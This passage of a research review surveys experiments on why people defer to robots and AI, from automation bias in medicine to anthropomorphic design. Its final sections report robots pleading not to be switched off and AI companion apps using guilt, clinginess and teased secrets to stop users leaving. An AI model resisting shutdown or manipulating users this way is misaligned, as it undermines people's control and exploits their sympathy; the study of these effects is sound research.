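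Groups of people can exert pressure even when nobody in them has authority. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but when actors who spoke first all gave the same wrong answer, the volunteers went along with them about a third of the time. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 60 adults, who judged the lines alone, with three human actors, or with three small humanoid robots.

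The human actors made adults less accurate, and 83% of the wrong answers matched the actors'. The robots had no detectable effect. This is a useful test of the person route because people could see the correct answer for themselves and had no reason to rely on a machine's accuracy. The remaining reason to conform was the wish to fit in, which adults did not seem to feel toward robots. Vollmer and colleagues say the result challenges the theory that people automatically treat computers as social actors. However, each group had only 20 people, and bigger or more familiar robots might influence adults more.

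Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. Those who sat with robots were less accurate than those who worked alone, but only in the trials where the robots were wrong. In those trials, 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer, whereas random errors would match about half the time. The study had no group of children with human peers, because it is hard to train children to act as convincing confederates, so it can't show whether robots influence children as much as other children do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots into their school.

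### Professionals who give up a correct judgement

Most people who work with AI are free to ignore its recommendations, but they can still defer too much. Researchers on automation bias distinguish errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Many of the early examples came from aviation. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not. They complied even though a cockpit alert has no human-like features such as a face, a name or feelings.

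Medical studies from 2025 and 2026 better show how often trained people abandon a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake. Under time pressure, they did not adopt wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

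The 7% figure makes the experts look more resistant than they were. It is a share of all cases, including those in which wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. A hospital would want to know how often experts give in when they are right and the AI is wrong, and that rate must be higher.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much bigger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms next to suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These radiologists saw each suggestion before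 they had settled on a rating, which probably made it harder to resist. Part of the fall also occurred because they no longer had the help of a correct suggestion.

People who agree with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, doctors still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), since hard cases mislead both doctors and software. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Without the hidden-suggestion group, the AI would have seemed responsible for all 57%.

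Fluent text can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial compared good and bad advice from the same chatbot, so it shows that wrong content did harm but not whether the conversational style added to it.

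Experience helps people resist wrong advice from AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of medical studies, found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

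People may also defer less to a machine when they have a stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. People who are paid by the task have good reason to click "agree", because finishing faster earns them more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort, which fits this explanation. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors.

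### Moral advice from a robot

Accuracy is harder to check when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US military cadets through a three-month course in which each worked with an assistant on simulated military operations. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. At the end, the cadets had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. Sacrificing all the civilians would result in four million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would result in six million.

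After each cadet made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The same assistant then advised minimising civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to exactly their first choice.

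Many cadets advised by a robot questioned its right to advise them on moral matters. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet with a human adviser called him an idiot, but none in that group doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning. Some of the cadets who doubted the robot kept their original answer, so the group averages do not show that people follow a robot's moral advice while denying its moral authority.

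Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral decisions as effectively as humans. The rates for robots and humans were nearly identical, but the groups were so small that the true rates could differ by about 25 points. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answer without advice.

The cadets' explanations suggest that they were persuaded. After the first recommendation, many wrote that their new choice had the lowest number of deaths, and no more than 8% of the explanations were anything like "I was following the adviser". People are not always good at explaining their own choices, but the advice did contain a reason that the cadets could weigh. Both groups also received the advice in writing, so the robot's face and voice played no part when they made their decision. The second recommendation was easier to accept because most cadets had leaned toward protecting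 civilians from the start.

### Why an order differs from a recommendation

People can obey an order they think is bad because they believe the other party has a right to give it, or because refusing would be awkward or have bad consequences. Some of the Manitoba participants, for example, argued with a robot and suspected that it was broken, but kept renaming files. People who accept a recommendation, by contrast, usually come to believe it, at least enough to act on it. The pathologists who gave up a correct estimate did so without pressure from anyone. People may also accept a recommendation to avoid the work of checking it, without respecting the machine or having much belief in it.

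Researchers often attribute people's compliance with robots to trust, but Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) question that link in *More Than Trust*. Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the result. A rival explanation is that his volunteers believed in the scientific purpose of the study and wanted to help. Under either explanation, a robot with no institution behind it should get much less obedience than one in a laboratory.

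The two mechanisms should also fail in different ways. A visible mistake gives people a reason to reject a machine's advice, but it does not remove the machine's right to give orders. This may be why people still obeyed the faulty robot in the Hertfordshire house, while many stopped following the robots in the virtual fires. An order should lose force when the person behind it leaves the room, as it does in Milgram's procedure, but a recommendation does not necessarily do so. The doctors who consulted ChatGPT did so by choice.

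### When people discount machines

People also reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a gullet disease, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16% of cases and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than others to change a correct first diagnosis to an incorrect one despite a correct AI suggestion.

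Studies of different professions have found different levels of deference to AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) tested a group made up mostly of nurses, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations although they trusted them less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgment. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, where they had good reason to feel confident.

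Visible errors also put people off. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites evidence that people tolerate imperfection less in machines than in humans, and some of its participants complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn. Unhelpful feedback may have reduced the robots' authority more than the human coaches'. The cadets' comments suggest that people also look for reasons to discount a machine when the question is moral, and Saunderson and Nejat's results suggest that a robot can provoke resistance just by acting as the boss.

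The same group of people can both accept wrong advice from an AI and reject correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians who disagreed with an AI switched to its diagnosis 79% of the time. Professors switched only 66% of the time, but when they rejected the AI's recommendation, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so deference to the AI can explain at most 13.

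## Does a body, a voice or a human manner raise compliance?

Much of the software that misled pathologists and radiologists had no face, voice or name, so people defer even to machines that do not seem human, though seeming human might make them defer more. In experiments comparing machines with and without human-like cues, people usually noticed the cues and often liked them, but in many of these experiments they did not follow the advice more often.

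### A body in the room

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does.

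The robot's verdicts were worthless because it could not process images and disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, whether or not they were right. It had warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. But participants never found out whether their answers were correct, so they could not judge the robot by its track record.

The first experiment had 135 students. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. They also reversed their decision about the missile in 61.9% of disagreements. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was right in those rounds only when the student's first answer was wrong, which was about 28% of the time. Over the whole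 session, accuracy fell by about half as much, because it barely changed when the robot agreed.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was by the usual definition, since the robot had no reliability at all. But trusting the robot was not obviously foolish, because the students were only 55% confident in their first answers on average and the experimenters had introduced the robot as a partner that would help. Even a very careful student, who reasoned that two good judges should agree more than half the time, had too little evidence to tell a good robot from a random one. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student in only about two-thirds of rounds, and would have had about a one-in-six chance of agreeing in six or fewer of the 12 rounds.

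About half the students sat two metres from the robot, a life-sized humanoid with an animated face. The others saw the same robot projected on a wall at the same height. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often students reversed their identifications or missile decisions, although they rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.86).

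An experiment that Bainbridge and colleagues published in 2011 had found the opposite. As Holbrook and colleagues describe it, people complied more with a robot's odd suggestions, such as throwing books in the trash, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on a screen. Later studies have not consistently reproduced this effect. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that their robot may have been so human-like in both versions that a body could add little. The tasks also differed. It is awkward to refuse a request from someone standing in front of you, but the identification task had a right answer, and the robot's presence gave no information about it.

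A body can also get compliance without looking human. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) built a robot from a small table on wheels. It rolled up to students who thought their experiment was over, carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 questions for no reward. The robot had no face and did not speak, yet 32 of the 44 students picked up the tablet. Students answered significantly more questions when the table was 95 centimetres tall than when it was 132 centimetres, although people tend to comply more with taller humans. Designers therefore can't predict how people will treat a robot from how they treat each other. The study had no comparison group that found the tablet lying on a chair, so it can't show how much the robot increased compliance.

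### Human looks and human speech

In their second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues varied how human-like the robot was. 423 American adults did the drone task online, each with one of three virtual robots. One was the humanoid from the first experiment. Another was a machine with cameras and no face, which spoke in the same voice and made the same remarks, such as "I don't agree". The third was the same machine, but during the task it only displayed its verdict in a text box.

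| Robot | Rated human-likeness (1–5) | Rated intelligence (1–5) | Reversals when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Machine that talked | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| Machine that used a text box | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

Compliance was 67.9% with the most human-like robot and 65.1% with the least human-like, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. Across all three robots, people reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and 2.2% when it agreed. That difference of 65.1 points is about 23 times the difference between the most and least human-like robots. The humanoid's face and gestures seem to have added nothing, since people complied with the talking machine at least as often without them.

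Even the 2.8-point difference is uncertain. With about 140 people per group and six disagreements each, the margin of error is at least 4.5 points either way. In the paper's statistical model, which also used the rounds where the robot agreed, the difference in identifications was significant, but the result for missile decisions was borderline. Holbrook and colleagues argue that a small effect still matters at scale. They are right if the effect is real, since 2.8 points would mean 28,000 extra reversals over a million disagreements.

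The experiment may also understate the effect of human-likeness. The ratings of the three robots differed by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, partly because even the text-box machine explained the task aloud at the start. An image-sorting task also suits a machine with cameras. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that a humanoid would have a bigger advantage if people had to judge someone's intentions or negotiate.

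Changes in confidence hint that people complied with the humanoid and the text box for different reasons. People who stuck to their answer lost 10.6 points of confidence on a 100-point scale when they disagreed with the humanoid, compared with 7.1 when they disagreed with the text box. Those who gave way gained only 2.6 points with the humanoid, compared with 6.8 with the text box. The humanoid may have made it less comfortable to disagree, while the text box may have done more to convince people that it was right.

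In both experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to change their answer when it disagreed. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85, and those who saw a bigger gap in the robot's favour changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people gave way at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who has just deferred to a robot several times has a motive to think it was clever.

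### A voice

Waytz and colleagues reported in 2014 that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name and a human voice. This is one of the best-known results in favour of human-like design. But the car did the driving, so trusting it meant being comfortable as a passenger. The experiment did not test whether people would follow the car's advice.

Research on voice assistants has a similar limit. According to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, human-like voices made assistants more enjoyable to use, and this enjoyment lowered people's sense of the security risk and their intention to stop using the assistant. A pleasant voice could therefore make people careless about what they say near a device, but this finding doesn't show whether such a voice makes them do what the device says.

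Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a randomised experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform that used a voice chatbot to help dispatch loads. Telling drivers that they were dealing with a chatbot reduced their response rate by about 11%. Giving the chatbot more human speech, with features such as interjections, increased the response rate. The drivers were doing their ordinary jobs, so trust in a university or a wish to please an experimenter cannot explain the result.

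The disclosure result suggests another explanation for the effect of the voice. Drivers who did not know the caller was a machine may have taken it for a person, and a well-placed "um" would help with that. If so, the human-like speech worked by hiding that the caller was a machine, rather than by making a known machine more persuasive. In nearly all the other experiments, participants knew they were dealing with a machine. Drivers also had their own reasons to respond to an offer of work, so the result is weak evidence on whether a human-like voice could get them to accept a bad offer.

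### A name, a photograph and the word "I"

A text chatbot has fewer human cues, so their effects are easier to separate. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers tested all eight combinations of its name ("David" or "bot#156"), image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer) and writing style (friendly and human, or like a machine giving instructions).

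Writing style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, raising its rating by 0.29 on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised it by 0.20, and the name by less than 0.01. Together, the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the chatbot. The rest came from other sources, including differences between participants, which fits the view that anthropomorphism happens in the observer.

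None of the cues, alone or combined, had a significant direct effect on trust. But people who found the chatbot more human-like did trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues raise trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. The correlations could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

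Suppose Reani and colleagues are right and the whole correlation is causal. The human style of writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations, so it would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.18 × 0.39 = 0.07 standard deviations. Even a study of 1,256 people is too small to detect such an effect reliably, so the failure to find a direct effect doesn't refute the theory. But even if the theory is right, a designer would gain very little trust from this style of writing.

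First-person speech has a longer history as a cue. Nass and Moon listed a computer's failure to call itself "I" among the signs that it is not human. Apple's guidelines for Siri advised designers to avoid personal pronouns, but language models now use "I", as Cohn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Their experiment varied a system's wording and whether people read or heard it. The findings again concern judgements rather than actions. In Reani and colleagues' summary, people who saw the system as more human-like thought its information was more accurate and worried less about the consequences of errors.

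### Warmth

Friendliness is the human-like cue that users of today's chatbots meet most often. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether friendliness makes people accept wrong answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was designed to give each person three right answers and three wrong ones. One version was neutral. The other gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, began with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to talk more. People could open a web search with a button on the page or use any other source.

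Warmth made people agree with the chatbot more often when it was wrong, but made no significant difference when it was right. This is one of the few results in which a human-like manner increased compliance specifically with bad advice. Warmth did not significantly lower people's accuracy, perhaps because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also did not change how often people checked its answers elsewhere. Some participants always checked and others never did, depending mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots.

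Yazan and colleagues think that warmth sways people when they are uncertain. An effect that appears in only one half of the data needs replication, but Oleksa (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, found a similar pattern. In that study, 108 people gave a judgement on a scale for each of four moral dilemmas, received a chatbot's advice, and could then revise their answer. The thesis measured compliance as the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

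*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)*

Someone who first answers 20, is advised to answer 60 and settles on 30 has a weight of advice of 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. By this measure, participants did not follow a caring chatbot, or one that treated the dilemma as a shared problem, significantly more than a neutral one. Those who were unsure of their first answer did follow the caring chatbot more than the neutral one. This effect is tentative, because Oleksa found it in an exploratory analysis and participants did not notice any meaningful difference between the three chatbots. If people could not tell the caring chatbot from the neutral one, the overall null result is also weak evidence that warmth does not raise compliance.

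Health advice is a more worrying case, because people often look for it when they are anxious. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false claims. People trusted a more conversational version more, because it weakened the idea that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study, adds that the conversational version greeted people, made small talk, remembered earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter. People found it less cold, though no more accurate or objective, and trusted its false claims more as a result.

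The experiment measured trust and credibility without requiring anyone to take a remedy or skip a medicine. Yazan and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of financial advice, where people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more even though its guidance was worse. The trust was clearly misplaced in both cases, but neither finding shows how often people would act on it.

### Human-like design in ten countries

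Most of this research comes from a few rich Western countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or feelings.

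In the first study, of 1,100 people, about 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like. When they explained why in their own words, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul, although 75% had rated it as conscious on a questionnaire. People may say little about a chatbot's inner life unless a researcher brings it up.

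In the second study, 2,400 people in six of the countries each used one of four versions. The plainest had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The most human-like had a human emoji, a local name and informal language. It replied at varying speeds, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but not more intelligent or competent.

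To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money. The participant could send any number of them to the chatbot, which received triple that number and decided how many to return. Someone who sent 40 points, for example, would keep 60, and the chatbot would receive 120. The person would finish with 110 points if the chatbot returned 50, but only 60 if it returned nothing. The more people trust the chatbot to share, the more they should send.

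People sent almost identical amounts to the most human-like chatbot and the plainest one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. With about 600 people in each group, the study could rule out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either. People did engage more with the human-like version, by about 0.25 standard deviations, so they were not ignoring the design. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the small robot studies provide.

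But sending points differs from following advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points, so the game tested whether people expected it to be generous, not whether they expected it to be right. A friendly manner would presumably do most to make people expect generosity, which makes the result more striking. However, four minutes of small talk about food may not create the trust that matters when someone asks for medical or financial help. All four versions also ran on the same sociable model, and voices or bodies might have stronger effects. Three of the paper's four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots, though they have published their data.

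The average may also hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilian participants said they trusted a more human-like chatbot more and were more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants said they trusted the chatbot less when it had a human name and informal style without the added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are used to human-like machines and notice when one seems inauthentic.

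These national differences are much less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 people per country, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The paper reports six outcomes in six countries, with three comparisons for each, which makes 108 tests. If human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five would still look significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory, but they also conclude that regulation should adapt to culture, and the comparisons are weak support for that conclusion.

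### Liked more and followed less

Sidney Scott-Sharoni's doctoral research suggests that human-likeness can even reduce compliance. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answers and could change their own. The more human-like they rated the agent, the less they changed their answers. This is a correlation, and it resembles the result of the population quiz, in which people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious did not take its advice more often.

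In another experiment, a voice agent gave people advice on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one's advice more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias. If people think machines are more objective than humans, an agent that sounds human loses that advantage.

In a third experiment, people played a prisoner's dilemma with an agent, each deciding whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Scott-Sharoni predicted that people would retaliate against a human-like agent that failed to cooperate, and they did become less cooperative with it over time. Their behaviour toward the robotic agent stayed steady. The human-like agent did trigger resentment here, so treating a machine as a person may lead people to hold grudges against it as well as to be more polite to it.

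The last experiment used a self-driving car simulator, where people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. The university's article says that the human-like agent was less effective across all the experiments and concludes that robotic agents are better when safety depends on compliance. The driving result does not obviously support that conclusion, and the article gives no figures or group sizes. The experiments provide some evidence that people can like an agent more without following it more, but weaker evidence that a robotic manner reliably makes people obey.

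### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Reani and colleagues cite a review pooling many studies that found human-like design had a robust positive effect on trust in robots. Oleksa cites another, covering more than 100 studies of robots, chatbots and virtual agents, that found higher trust and a greater intention to use them. But these reviews measured trust and intention, not whether people followed advice. In Scott-Sharoni's experiments and the population quiz, favourable ratings did not carry over into behaviour. This pattern does not hold in every study. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no general rise in stated trust, and warmth did change behaviour in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

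The kind of request seems to matter too. When people have to identify a photograph or answer a trivia question, rejecting the machine's answer is not rude, and they mainly want to know whether it is right. Human-like cues can help more when the machine asks for a favour. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment by Wills and colleagues in which people complied more with a robot's request for a donation when the robot used appropriate gaze and facial expressions. Human-like features or physical presence also helped Bainbridge's robot and the freight chatbot, which both asked people to do something. Scott-Sharoni's research doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its moral questions had no single right answer and people still preferred to follow the robotic agent.

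People stereotype machines as objective, but also as cold and unable to understand a person's situation. Human-like cues may weaken both parts of this stereotype. A friendly health assistant loses little by seeming less objective if its users mostly want to feel understood, but an agent that helps with trivia loses its main advantage. This could reconcile Liao and Sundar's result with Scott-Sharoni's and explain why the average effect in some experiments is close to zero. It is a guess, because no one has tested the same agents on both tasks.

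Whether human-likeness raises compliance may depend on how competent the system seems. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that human-likeness raises trust only when people also think that the system is capable and shares their goals. Their own manipulation changed neither perceived competence nor trust. In the drone experiments, people's ratings of the robot's intelligence predicted how often they gave way to it. But in the first of those experiments, people rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projected one and did not comply with it more. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary perceived competence and perceived human-likeness independently, which none of these studies did.

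There is stronger evidence that a person's own uncertainty raises compliance. In the drone experiments, people who changed their answer when the machine disagreed had been about 50% confident in it, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs. Any machine can exploit that doubt by disagreeing, whatever it looks like. The results on warmth suggest that a friendly manner might raise compliance further when people are unsure, but so far they come from one experiment with 199 people and an exploratory analysis in a student's thesis.

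## Pleas, displayed feelings and attachment

A display of fear or need seems to give people a reason to do what a system asks, which a friendly manner alone does not. If a machine appears frightened, refusing its request looks unkind, so a considerate person may comply without thinking the machine is right about anything. Pleas therefore test more directly than advice does whether people treat machines as persons, because belief in a machine's accuracy can't easily explain why someone would grant a plea.

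### Switching off a robot that objects

In 2018, Horstmann and colleagues tested this with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao, the small humanoid robot that the Manitoba team had used as a supervisor. The participant and the robot planned a week of activities and then played a question game, while a hidden experimenter chose the robot's lines. For some participants the robot was sociable, joking about eating a pizza as big as itself and saying it was looking forward to its birthday. For others it was functional, recording each answer and moving on.

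The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the data needed saving and that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot stayed silent with about half of them. It told the rest, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who did not hear it. Whether the robot had been sociable or functional did not significantly affect this choice. The plea's 28-point effect is ten times the gap between the most and least human-like robots in the drone experiment, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 to 43 points.

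Participants could easily grant the robot's plea, though, because they had no reason to switch it off and lost nothing by leaving it on for a few minutes. Someone who stops an AI system at work normally has a reason. Even without one, 70% of the people who heard the plea switched the robot off.

Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said the choice was theirs, two wanted to see whether the robot would go on interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Some gave more than one reason. One man wrote that a good human would not put anyone in a position to feel fear. Most of these people treated the robot, at least for the moment, as something with feelings or wishes.

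The experiment did not test an unemotional objection, such as the robot saying that it was still copying a file. Some participants might have left the robot on for that reason too, as people in the virtual fires followed a robot that merely told them an exit was closer. So the result shows that an emotional objection works, but not how much of the effect came from the emotion.

The hesitation times are harder to interpret. Among the people who switched the robot off, those who heard the plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for the others. People waited longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a functional robot objected. When a sociable robot objected, they waited only 6.2 seconds, not much longer than the 5.1 seconds they waited when it stayed silent.

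Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a robot that had only been recording answers contradicted people's impression of it, so people needed time to make sense of it. This seems plausible, and would mean the longest delays came more from surprise than from sympathy. People liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked the robot more felt more stressed after the decision, but liking it did not make them wait longer. Times in the functional group also varied greatly, so a few very slow people may have raised its average considerably.

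A robot's earlier behaviour mattered more in an experiment that Christoph Bartneck and others published in 2007. According to IEEE Spectrum, people played a game with a robot for about eight minutes and were then told to switch it off, which would "erase all of its memory and personality forever". The robot begged them not to. People hesitated for 34.5 seconds if it had been intelligent and agreeable during the game, and for 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. The robot begged in every condition, so the begging cannot explain the difference. People may have been reluctant to destroy something that seemed valuable, whereas Horstmann's participants were switching off a robot that would start up again.

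Everyone in the 2007 experiment eventually switched the robot off. IEEE Spectrum describes them as free to leave it on, but Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* says a scientist who was watching made them switch it off. If Popular Science is right, the scientist's authority outweighed the robot's plea in every case.

Two other experiments that Horstmann and colleagues describe fit this reading. In one, Bartneck and others repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot as the learner. Many participants felt sorry for the robot, but all of them went up to 450 volts, compared with 40% in the matching version with a human learner. In the other, every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, but that robot had few human features, so it may not have triggered much sympathy.

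### Companions that resist a goodbye

All these robots followed scripts and asked for help once. Companion apps, which run on language models and offer friendship or romance, are a closer match to today's systems. Their users try to leave rather than switch anything off.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 12% to 23% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. Unlike closing the window, a farewell gives the app advance notice that the user is leaving.

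The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a refusal to let them go. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no such replies, so a companion app can work without them.

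The audit can't show where the manipulation came from. The companies have a financial motive to keep people talking. But Character.ai, for example, hosts millions of user-made characters, and some may be clingy because their creators wanted them that way. The language model could also have learned this behavior from romantic fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

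| Reply to the farewell | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Said it had one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complained that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protested that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
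| Said it existed only for the user and needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but the plea, "Please don't leave, I need you!", was among the weakest. It added an average of 26 seconds out of a possible ten minutes and made people much keener to quit the app. Hinting at an untold secret added three times as much time without making people keener to quit. The hint relied on curiosity, which any source can create by holding something back, rather than on a display of distress.

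The participants' own ratings support this. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear the secret, and anger explained some of the replies to the other tactics, such as objections. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. The result for guilt is some evidence against the idea that pleas work by making people feel responsible for the machine, although De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes.

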